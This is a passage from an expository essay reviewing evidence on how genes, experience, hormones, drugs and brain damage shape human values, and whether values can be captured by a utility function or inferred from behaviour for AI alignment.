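Twin researchers usually call the remaining share, *e²*, the non-shared environment. It covers everything that made identical twins from the same home differ, including chance variation in how their brains grew and careless answers on the questionnaire, as well as experiences such as a different teacher or an illness. When Kandler and colleagues corrected for unreliable answers, the average *e²* for eight values fell from 65% to 50%. In *Nonshared environment*, Turkheimer and Waldron (2000) reviewed studies that had measured particular differences in siblings' experiences, and found that those differences accounted for only a small part of *e²*. To find out how experience affects values, researchers have to pick a particular experience and follow its effects.

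Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel did this for economic history in *Depression Babies* (2011). They used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated each respondent's lifetime experience of the stock market as a weighted average of past returns:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{\text{age}-1} w_k R_{t-k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{(\text{age}-k)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{\text{age}-1} (\text{age}-j)^{\lambda}}$$

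*R* is the market's return *k* years before the survey, and *λ* determines how quickly old memories fade. They estimated *λ* from the data and found that recent years counted more. If *λ* is 1, last year's crash makes up a fifteenth of a 30-year-old's experience but only a thirtieth of a 60-year-old's, so the same crash should affect young people more.

People who had lived through low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did invested less of their money in them. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age, income and the year of the survey, so differences in age or income don't fully explain the result. But people with bad experiences also expected lower returns in future, so part of the effect comes from their beliefs about the market rather than a greater dislike of risk.

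A twin study would miss this effect almost entirely. Twins are the same age, so they have lived through the same market. Researchers also routinely adjust scores for age before comparing twins, as Kandler and colleagues did, which removes most differences between people born in different years. An experience can therefore change a whole generation without affecting the estimates of heritability or the shared environment.

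### How stable adults' values are

Stability in values can mean that people keep their rank relative to one another, or that the group's average stays the same. If everyone in a group becomes more cautious by the same amount, their rank order stays the same even though every person has changed. Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed young Italian adults for eight years from about age 20 and found that they largely kept their rank order on Schwartz's values.

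Average moral values differ with age. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) surveyed 835 Americans and 1,659 Britons. The oldest scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on the foundations that bind groups together, such as loyalty, authority and purity, while concern about harm was about the same at all ages. A comparison at a single date can't show whether people come to hold these values more strongly as they age or whether earlier generations always did.

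Major life changes can shift people's values, but people also choose many of those changes because of their values. Bardi and colleagues (2014) separated the two by following police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who moved to Britain. Near the start, all three groups already had values suited to their new situation. Further change in that direction was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most. Lönnqvist and colleagues studied Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. After the move they cared more about universalism and security and less about power and achievement, but by a later follow-up their values had moved back towards where they started. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018) also found that new mothers came to give more weight to conservation values.

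War can also have lasting effects. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), by Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, brought together nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People exposed to violence tended to take more part in community life and to be more generous in experiments, though this generosity seemed to favour their own group. Since armies and militias don't choose victims at random, researchers had to rule out the possibility that cooperative people were more likely to be attacked.

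The 1969 US draft lottery came close to being an experiment of this kind. It assigned draft numbers to young men by date of birth, and those with low numbers were more likely to be sent to Vietnam. Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, used surveys of the same people taken at school in 1965 and again after the lottery. Men with low numbers had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic, whether or not they served, and traces of the difference remained in the 1990s. Genes and upbringing can't explain the difference, because chance decided who got which number. But men can oppose a war that may kill them without changing their values, so the later traces are better evidence of changed values than the first reaction.

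Evidence about parents' influence is much weaker. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which restrictive parenting in early childhood was associated with more conformity and less self-direction 26 years later. But they point out that restrictive parents may also pass on genes that incline their children to conform.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Studies of siblings' DNA could separate genes from upbringing better than twin studies do. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a genetic difference between two full siblings cannot reflect a difference between their families. If polygenic scores for values predicted differences between siblings as well as they predict differences between strangers, upbringing would be unlikely to explain the predictions. Researchers would need good questionnaire data on values from a very large number of genotyped siblings.

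To decide between Miller and shard theory, researchers would have to measure inborn drives early in life, such as how strongly babies respond to faces, novelty or distress, and then measure the same people's values as adults. If Byrnes is right, genes influence loyalty or tolerance mostly through these drives and through differences in how people learn. If a large genetic influence on a particular value remained after researchers had measured both well and accounted for them, the genome would shape values more specifically than he and Turner think.

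Studying more lotteries would help show how much experience explains. Governments and schools sometimes allocate visas, school places or military service by chance. Years later, researchers could question both the people who were selected and the people who were not, asking separately what they want and what they believe.

None of this would reveal where universal values come from, because people don't differ in them. The most informative people for that question are the few who lack something nearly everyone else has. Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied 12 people who had never been able to feel pain. Without emotional cues, these people underestimated how much an injury would hurt, but they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. They had therefore learned to recognise a harm they had never felt, although recognising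 another person's pain is not the same as caring about it.

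## Whether hormones and other body chemistry change what people value

If values depend on the body, changing its chemistry should change them. Researchers can test this by raising a hormone for a few hours and comparing the effects with those of a placebo, whereas they cannot randomly assign people's genes or childhoods. Such experiments bear on Heylighen's view that hormones are among the body's selectors, and on Miller's claim that organs have values.

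One view is that body chemistry is part of what makes up a person's values, so a large enough change in it gives the person different values. If so, people should make different trade-offs after such a change even when their mood, attention and beliefs stay the same, and they should stand by those choices while the change lasts. Another view is that values stay fixed and chemistry alters only mood, attention and effort. For example, a parent who shouts at a child after a sleepless night has probably not stopped valuing patience. On this view, a drug's effect on choices should disappear once researchers account for mood and attention, and people should regret what they chose under its influence.

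People's choices can also change while their values stay the same. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a meal is worth more to a hungrier animal, but eating doesn't change the animal's set points. Likewise, someone who wants soup at noon but not at one o'clock may have the same values at both times and be less hungry at one. A change in how people weigh something unrelated to their bodily needs, such as a stranger's honesty or pain, would be better evidence that chemistry had changed their values.

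### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, and in animals it affects social bonds. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo. Fifty minutes later, the students played a game for real money in which an investor and a trustee each started with 12 units. The investor could send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and the experimenter tripled whatever he sent. The trustee could then return as much as he liked. If the investor sent all 12, the trustee held 48 units and could either return half, which left both men better off, or keep everything.

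The 29 investors on oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and the 29 on placebo sent 8.1. Several checks suggested that the hormone had acted on trust itself. When a random mechanism with the same odds replaced the trustee, both groups sent 7.5 units, so oxytocin had not made people more willing to gamble. It also had not changed the investors' mood or made them expect to get more back. Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that oxytocin made the investors less averse to betrayal. The first view predicts this, since betrayal would matter less to the investors even though their mood and beliefs had not changed.

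However, the result was statistically fragile. Its p-value of 0.029 came from a test that looked for an effect in only one direction, and an ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.057. With 29 people in each group, a difference must be about three quarters of a standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015) combined the study with six later ones, for a total of 481 people, and found an average effect of 0.077 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.124 to 0.278. They also doubted that the spray reliably reaches the brain. They knew of only one human experiment that had found a rise in oxytocin in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and it had given oxytocin to three people.

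A more striking oxytocin result also failed to replicate. Sixty people answered questions about their sexual habits and fantasies and handed in their answers in an envelope. In the placebo group 80% sealed and taped the envelope, but only 7% of the oxytocin group did. The experimenter knew who had received which spray. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports that the same laboratory repeated the test twice with the experimenter unaware of who had received which spray, and found no effect. The repeats rule out a large effect but not a small one.

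Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, then joined a replication with 677 men in Germany and Belgium (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020, *Oxytocin and Trust*). The team registered its main hypothesis in advance. Some of the men first sat together in groups of eight, much as in the original experiment, while others never met. The researchers expected oxytocin to increase trust most among the men who had met, but it had no effect on them. It did seem to increase trust among men who had not met and who had scored low on a questionnaire about trusting others. Nobody had predicted this result, and the researchers advised caution about it.

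*Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, a 2026 paper by Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, including Fehr, tested that pattern directly in 359 low-trusting men, who played anonymously. Those on oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money. But *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, by Kroll, Schruers and colleagues, tested 211 people, added 321 from the earlier replication, and found at most a negligible effect, with no sign that it depended on how trusting people were to begin with. A sample not restricted to low-trusting people contains fewer very distrustful ones, so it could miss an effect confined to them. A laboratory with no connection to the original study still needs to repeat the 2026 trial.

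Even if the effect is real, it may not be a change in values. In *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, a University of Zurich press release about the trial, Fehr suggests that the hormone may strengthen men's expectation that others will cooperate or reduce their fear of being cheated. A stronger expectation would be a change in belief, while less fear would be closer to a change in what matters to them. The trial did not test either explanation.

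The effect of oxytocin may also depend on a person's past. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes an experiment in which oxytocin increased donations among people who had suffered more adversity as children. This is a single subgroup result, and such results have often failed to hold up in oxytocin research.

### Testosterone, oestrogen and the pill

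Research on testosterone followed a similar course. *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (Zak, Kurzban and colleagues, 2009) tested 25 men on both testosterone and placebo and found them 27% less generous to strangers on testosterone. *Prejudice and truth about the effect of testosterone on human bargaining behaviour*, an experiment with women, found that testosterone instead led to fairer offers. Women who believed they had received testosterone made less fair offers, whether or not they had. *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration*, a 2022 study of 40 men, found that the hormone increased risk-taking when choices were framed positively and decreased it when they were framed negatively.

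Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, tested 1,000 men. Half received a nasal gel that raises testosterone in the blood by 60% to 80%. Half an hour later, all the men made decisions about sharing, trust, competition, risk and charity. The researchers had recorded nine predictions before they looked at the data, and none held. In the ultimatum game, the men on testosterone offered 5.5 cents more out of $10, with a 95% range from 8.5 cents less to 19.4 cents more. They refused 1.5 percentage points more of the unfair offers, with a range from 2.6 points fewer to 5.6 points more. Men who believed they had received testosterone offered somewhat less, but the difference was about a fifth as large as in the earlier experiment with women.

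Trials that gave men a single dose cannot show the effects of weeks of treatment, but trials with women have lasted longer. Zethraeus, Kocoska-Maras and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized trial of the effect of estrogen and testosterone*, gave 200 postmenopausal women oestrogen, testosterone or a placebo for four weeks. They found no significant effect on altruism, fairness, trust or attitudes to risk. Ranehill, Zethraeus and colleagues (2025), in *Oral contraceptives and women's preferences for facial masculinity and symmetry*, tested a claim from observational studies that women on the pill find masculine faces less attractive. According to PsyPost, 340 women took the pill or an identical-looking placebo for three months, and the pill did not change their preference for masculine faces. It also did not significantly change their altruism, financial risk-taking or willingness to compete.

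These trials leave out puberty, exposure before birth, and many things people value. For example, the trial with 1,000 men did not try to reproduce the effect that Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018) reported in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*. Drugs that suppress testosterone, which doctors prescribe for prostate cancer, usually reduce a man's interest in sex considerably. The large effects of testosterone on what people want found so far are on this bodily drive, while any short-term effects on fairness and generosity are very small.

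### The price of an electric shock

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, measured how much money people would give up to prevent pain. Each participant made 172 choices between options that combined money for the participant with mildly painful electric shocks, either for the participant or for an anonymous stranger. At the end the experimenters carried out one of the choices. Leaving aside a term for loss aversion, the researchers described the choices with the formula

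$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

Δ*m* is the extra money an option brings, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and *κ* is the weight on harm, from 0 for someone who ignores shocks to 1 for someone who ignores money. A person is indifferent when Δ*V* is zero, so the price of one shock is *κ*/(1 − *κ*). With money in pounds, a price of 35p means a *κ* of about 0.26, and 60p means 0.375.

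People on placebo put a price of 35p on a shock to themselves and 44p on a shock to a stranger. People who had taken citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, put the prices at 60p and 73p. In a second experiment, people who took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, no longer put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own. In total, they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did.

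The researchers ruled out several explanations that did not involve a change in values. The drugs did not change how much current it took to cause pain, and small changes in mood did not account for the effect of citalopram. Hesitation could not explain the results either. Citalopram might have made people hesitate, since the review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes evidence that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. But in some trials people had to press a key to reduce the number of shocks, so hesitating would have led to more shocks in those trials.

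The citalopram and levodopa results are better evidence than the hormone trials that chemistry can change how much weight healthy people give to a moral consideration. Citalopram also had larger effects on lighter people, who got a larger dose for their weight. But each group had fewer than 50 people, as in many early studies of oxytocin and testosterone. The p-values were 0.009 for citalopram's effect on the price of harm and 0.040 for levodopa's effect on the extra concern for strangers. Dreber and colleagues required a p-value below 0.005, so they would have called both results only suggestive.

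Experiments that lower serotonin support the same conclusion. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, a 2017 review, mentions one in which participants refused more offers in the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer costs the other player money. Crockett also led that experiment, so it provides less independent support than a result from another laboratory would.

A stronger aversion to harming others is not necessarily a moral improvement. *Normal Human Variation*, a paper on the ethics of enhancement, responds to critics who feared that drugs with this effect would discourage people from acting like the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253. The paper argues that the evidence concerned harm to innocent people, and that the other passengers stayed in their seats out of fear, not because they thought it wrong to stop the terrorist. Crockett's later experiment used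 real shocks instead of hypothetical dilemmas, but the person receiving them was also innocent.

### Hunger

A famous claim that hunger affects judges' decisions comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and two colleagues of more than a thousand parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session, and returned to about 65% after a break to eat. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges could produce much of the pattern by not starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer.

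Experiments have found little evidence that hunger makes people selfish. In four studies of 795 people by Jan Häusser and colleagues (2019), hungry participants had lower blood sugar but shared and cooperated about as much as the others, whether the stakes were money or food. Hunger did make people less patient in an experiment by Jordan Skrynka and Benjamin Vincent (2019), who tested the same 50 people when hungry and when fed. The effect was large for food and smaller for money and music downloads.

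Hormones have a much larger effect on the desire for food itself. A few people are born unable to make leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, and they are hungry nearly all the time. Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues (2007) studied two of them, aged 14 and 19, who rated pictures of food highly even just after a meal. After a week of leptin injections, their ratings depended on whether they had eaten, although they had hardly lost any weight.

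Researchers can show cause more directly in mice by switching the relevant nerve cells on and off. Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson (2011) made a group of cells in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons, respond to light. When they shone the light, well-fed mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. Other researchers had found that adult mice starve if they lose these cells. The cells' activity therefore makes mice want food, even when their bodies do not need it. It can also override other drives, since hungry mice will enter places that smell of a predator.

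A temporary state can leave a lasting preference. In 2015 Sternson's group reported that mice learned to avoid flavours and places that had been paired with activity in these cells. This fits the view that we learn values through inborn drives. It also shows how chemistry could affect a value long after the hormone level has returned to normal, although a preference for one flavour over another is very different from a commitment to honesty.

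### Cravings that drugs create and remove

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients who had never cared for gambling then begin to gamble compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour or binge eating in 17% of those on agonists and 7% of the rest. They surveyed patients at only one time, so other differences between the two groups could partly explain the gap. However, doctors have described many patients whose compulsion began after they started an agonist or increased the dose, and stopped after they came off it. People who take the same drugs for restless legs have developed the same compulsions, so Parkinson's disease alone cannot be the cause. Most patients on agonists had none of these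 problems, so the effect also depends on the person.

Semaglutide, a drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, reduces people's desire for food. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave it to 30 people with obesity for 12 weeks and compared the results with those from the same people on placebo. On the drug, they ate 24% less when they could eat as much as they liked. They also had fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty food.

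The results for alcohol are less consistent. In an early trial of 127 people with alcohol use disorder, exenatide, a related drug, did not reduce heavy drinking overall. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people for nine weeks. The semaglutide group craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, but did not drink on fewer days.

### Brain damage and moral judgement

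Drugs may change people's cravings without changing their moral opinions, but damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes seems to change the opinions themselves. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with such damage. In one, people are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby cry, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. The patients were more likely than healthy people, or people with damage elsewhere in the brain, to approve of causing one death to save several others. They gave ordinary answers to dilemmas that did not involve such direct, emotional harm.

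One explanation is that the patients no longer felt the horror that makes other people refuse. In the ultimatum game, patients with similar damage rejected more unfair offers than other people did, even though this cost them money, so the damage does not simply make people more calculating. Answers from six people to hypothetical questions are also limited evidence for a general claim.

The effects of frontal damage also depend on the age at which it happens. Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly towards others and reasoned about moral questions at a childish level. People injured as adults often behave badly as well, but they can usually still explain the rules. This suggests that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral values in childhood and to act on them as adults.

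### Who stands by the altered wants

When a drug changes what people want, whether they disown the new want depends on what it is. Many Parkinson's patients who gambled while taking dopamine agonists are horrified by what they lost. Didier Jambart, a Frenchman who gambled away his family's savings, sued the manufacturer of his drug and won damages. Other patients have taken up painting while taking the same kind of drug and are glad they did. People who take semaglutide usually wanted to eat less before they started, so the drug brings their appetite closer to a goal they already had.

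In these cases people judge the new craving, or its absence, by standards that the drug seems to have left unchanged. This supports the second view, although lawsuits and clinics over-represent people who regret what they did. The view must also allow that chemistry alters cravings as well as mood and attention. Patients with frontal damage may not judge their changes this way, because the damage can affect the judgement they would need.

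Sometimes people can choose between two states. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) treated a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease through electrodes in his brain. With the current on, he could move but was manic and ran up large debts, and with it off, he was clear-headed but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while the current was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He may have chosen this only so that he could move, so his choice doesn't show that he endorsed the values he had while manic.

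The evidence therefore supports the first view mainly for bodily drives. Hunger and sexual desire depend so directly on body chemistry that a large change in it can produce or remove them. Trust, fairness and generosity changed little in the large hormone trials. There is promising evidence that serotonin changes people's aversion to harming others, but studies with larger samples are needed.

### Models that leave the body out

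Leaving hormones out of a model of human values would make it only slightly less accurate about trust or fairness. Even the largest effect in the range Nave and colleagues calculated, 0.278 standard deviations, would mean that oxytocin accounts for only about 2% of the differences in how much people invest. A 2005 model that included the claim "oxytocin makes people trusting" would have been wrong about most people.

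A model without information about the body can make serious mistakes about appetite and compulsion. Suppose a program learns a man's preferences from his bank records during the year he takes a dopamine agonist. It would infer that he values gambling above his savings, and might recommend casinos to him. To avoid this, the program would need information about the prescription, what the man spent before it, and what he says about gambling when he is off the drug, but it would not need a body of its own.

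## Whether human values fit a utility function

A utility function could predict the spending of the man on the dopamine agonist and still misrepresent what he values. A function that represented his values accurately might not exist, or it might be too long to write, impossible to infer from what he does, or unsafe to maximise. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

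### What the axioms require

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit a utility function. Their axioms concern lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In the modern version there are four axioms, which must hold for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
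- Transitivity: a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them is better.

If preferences meet all four conditions, and only then, there is a function *u* such that

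$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that A and B give to each outcome *x*. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. In the earlier dinner example, eating vegetables alone scores 6 because the person likes it as much as a 50-50 chance of getting either of the other two dinners.

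Whether someone obeys the axioms depends on how an analyst describes the options. A shopper who takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple violates transitivity if an apple counts as the same outcome in each choice. The cycle disappears if "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and "an apple when the alternative was a cherry" count as different outcomes. An analyst can make any behaviour fit the axioms this way, but the resulting utility function predicts nothing about a new choice. The axioms are a real test only if the outcomes differ in ways that matter to the person. Gandhi's vow mattered to him, so eating meat before it and eating meat after it were different outcomes.

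### Evidence for a single scale in the brain

Heylighen holds that organisms never combine their evaluations into one number, and Pugh thought they did. Brain recordings from monkeys favour Pugh, at least for simple goods. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, and worked out from their choices how many drops of one were worth a drop of the other. Some nerve cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fired in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was. In a 2008 follow-up, a cell's response to one juice did not depend on which other juice was on offer. One would expect a common scale of value like this to produce transitive choices.

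Brain scans suggest something similar in people. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher (2012) reviewed scanning studies and concluded that a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes represents the value of food, money and other goods on a common scale. Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable (2013) pooled 206 studies and found that activity in this region and in part of the striatum rose with the value people placed on an option, both for money and for rewards such as food. Some other regions responded to very good and very bad outcomes alike, so they seem to track importance rather than value. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2007) found that patients with damage to the frontal region contradicted themselves more often when they compared pairs of foods, colours or famous people.

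A scanner, however, averages the activity of many cells at each point, so separate groups of cells for food and for money could look like one. The monkeys were choosing between juices, which are easier to compare than loyalty and honesty. Padoa-Schioppa also found in 2009 that the cells adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can stand for a large reward one day and a small one the next. That alone is compatible with a utility function, whose unit is arbitrary. But the brain may build a different scale for each choice, and a utility function requires the same scale for all of them.

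### Choices that break the axioms

Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953. Many people would take a certain million dollars over a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If nothing is worth zero, the first choice implies

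$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

and the second implies the opposite. No utility function over sums of money produces both choices.

Amos Tversky (1969) looked for violations of transitivity with five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some people ignored the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize each time, but chose the last gamble over the first because its odds were clearly better. Tversky had picked participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so his results don't show how common it is. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) reanalysed such experiments and found that transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment could explain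 most of the data.

Some people refuse to make comparisons at all. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned the director if he chose the other needs, and they thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When the choice was which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for deliberating.

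Such refusals need not violate continuity, which requires only that some risk be small enough to accept. A parent who says no amount of pleasure could justify risking a child's life seems to give that life infinite weight, yet still drives the child to the cinema, accepting a tiny risk of a fatal crash for an afternoon's fun. People may mainly object to weighing a life against money openly, because of what doing so reveals about a person.

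A function that only adds up benefits still fails here. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Adding money to a deal increased opposition among those who regarded the disputed land or rights as sacred. A utility function could represent this by giving "selling what is sacred" a low score, but whoever writes it would have to know about Miller's kinds of value, or at least this one.

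Other experiments cast doubt on whether people have settled preferences. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Hall and colleagues (2012) tested more serious judgments, using a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own opinion.

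The prices people are willing to pay can be equally unstable. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine, chocolates and other goods. Students with high numbers bid far more, though later experiments have generally found weaker effects. In the original experiment, students still tended to bid more for the better of two similar goods, so they seem to have had a ranking but no fixed idea of what the goods were worth. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic conclude that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it.

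### Errors or missing values

Defenders of utility functions can reply that these are errors around real values, just as people misjudge the length of lines in optical illusions even though the lines have a definite length. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) tested how consistently people choose. They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide budgets between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. On average, reducing the budgets by about 12% in the analysis would have removed every contradiction in a person's choices. People therefore came fairly close to maximising a utility function, although the task involved only money.

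Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey. When their later choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, many revised the choices, as if correcting a mistake. But when Slovic and Tversky (1974) explained the independence axiom to people who had broken it, many kept breaking it. The reply that violations are mistakes therefore works for some violations and some people.

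Recognising that two choices contradict each other also doesn't show which one is wrong. Someone who makes both of Allais's choices can become consistent by changing either. An analyst can average repeated answers if they cluster around a stable centre. Broad values seem to have such a centre, since the young Italians largely kept their rank order on Schwartz's values for eight years, but the price someone would pay for a box of chocolates may not.

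Preferential gaps are harder to dismiss as errors. A person has one when they think neither of two options is better but don't think the two are equal either. A traditional argument for the axioms is that anyone who breaks them can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each trade and end up with the option they started with, three pennies poorer. But someone with a preferential gap can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use arguments like this to deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility.

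A gap rules out a single utility function, but it doesn't rule out a formal specification. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) proved that if preferences satisfy the other axioms but not completeness, a whole set of utility functions can represent them. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set agrees:

$$A \succeq B \iff U_k(A) \ge U_k(B) \ \text{ for every } k$$

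Suppose the poor democracy scores 10 for freedom and 2 for security, and the rich dictatorship scores 2 and 10. One function gives freedom three times the weight of security, so it scores the countries 32 and 16. Another gives security three times the weight of freedom, so it scores them 16 and 32. Since the two functions rank the countries in opposite orders, neither country is better, and a small improvement in either one doesn't change that, just as in a gap. The set of functions is well defined, but it doesn't determine which country a machine should choose.

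Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not align AI with human preferences even if those preferences were complete. Smart and colleagues summarise the approach they reject in three assumptions: preferences represent human values adequately, rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and aligning AI with data about preferences makes it safe. Expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so it counts a sadist with consistent preferences as rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards for its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. This resembles the way people judge a doctor or a lawyer without first working out a utility function for humanity. Writing standards for a role is a smaller task, but whoever writes them still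 has to deal with cases that nobody foresaw, and negotiation can produce a bad standard if some of the people affected have little bargaining power.

### Twenty-four criteria

Even if a function exists, it might be too long to write. In Heylighen's example, someone buying a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability, bulk and sustainability, and whether the seller deserves support. He argues that even if the list stopped at 24 criteria, nobody could score every product on each one or determine how much each should count, and that the criteria might not simply add up.

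If they do add up, the function needs 24 weights. If each pair of criteria can also interact, as when beauty matters more in something bulky, there are 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 further numbers. Three-way interactions add 24 × 23 × 22 / 6 = 2,024 more. All of these together would fit on a few pages, so writing them down is not the difficulty. Somebody also has to find them out. A choice between two products reveals at most one bit of information, and measuring a number to within about 1% takes seven bits. The minimum effort for one buyer, at ten seconds per choice, would be:

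| Function includes | Numbers | Choices needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 24 | 168 | 28 minutes |
| Weights and pairs | 300 | 2,100 | 6 hours |
| Weights, pairs and triples | 2,324 | 16,268 | 45 hours |
| Every combination | 16,777,215 | 117 million | 37 years |

But most of these interactions may not need separate measurement. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa showed in 1976 that if people's attitudes to risk on any group of criteria do not depend on how an option scores on the others, the whole function has the form

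$$1 + kU = \prod_{i=1}^{24}\left(1 + k\,k_i\,u_i\right)$$

or is a plain weighted sum. Here *u* is the score on each criterion and *k_i* its weight, and the weights determine the remaining constant *k*. Multiplying out the brackets produces every one of the 16 million combinations from 24 weights. The condition sometimes fails (few people care about the colour of a car without brakes), and each failure adds numbers. How long the function is therefore depends on how people's criteria actually interact, which counting the possible interactions can't reveal.

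Heylighen adds that programs which weigh criteria in this way rarely make better decisions than an experienced person, but research on prediction suggests otherwise. William Grove and colleagues (2000) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas and statistical rules in 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, and the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Those predictions could be checked against right answers, though, while a choice between safety and sustainability may not have one. Weights also matter less when the criteria mostly agree. If the safest pram is also the cheapest and the prettiest, almost any weights will rank it first.

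Most of the length of a utility function written as weighted scores probably comes from specifying how to score each criterion. A formula can refer to elegance with one symbol, but a machine needs a way to recognise elegance in a pram, a proof or an apology. Heylighen's point that people are unaware of most of their criteria is therefore a better argument for the complexity of value than the number of weights. It doesn't prove that no short description exists, since people are also unaware of the rules of grammar they follow, and linguists have written many of those down.

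### Inferring values from behaviour

If nobody can write the function, a machine cannot work it out just by watching people, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so more data cannot help. The observer has to divide this behaviour, *π*, into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Any pair for which *p*(*R*) = *π* fits the behaviour perfectly.

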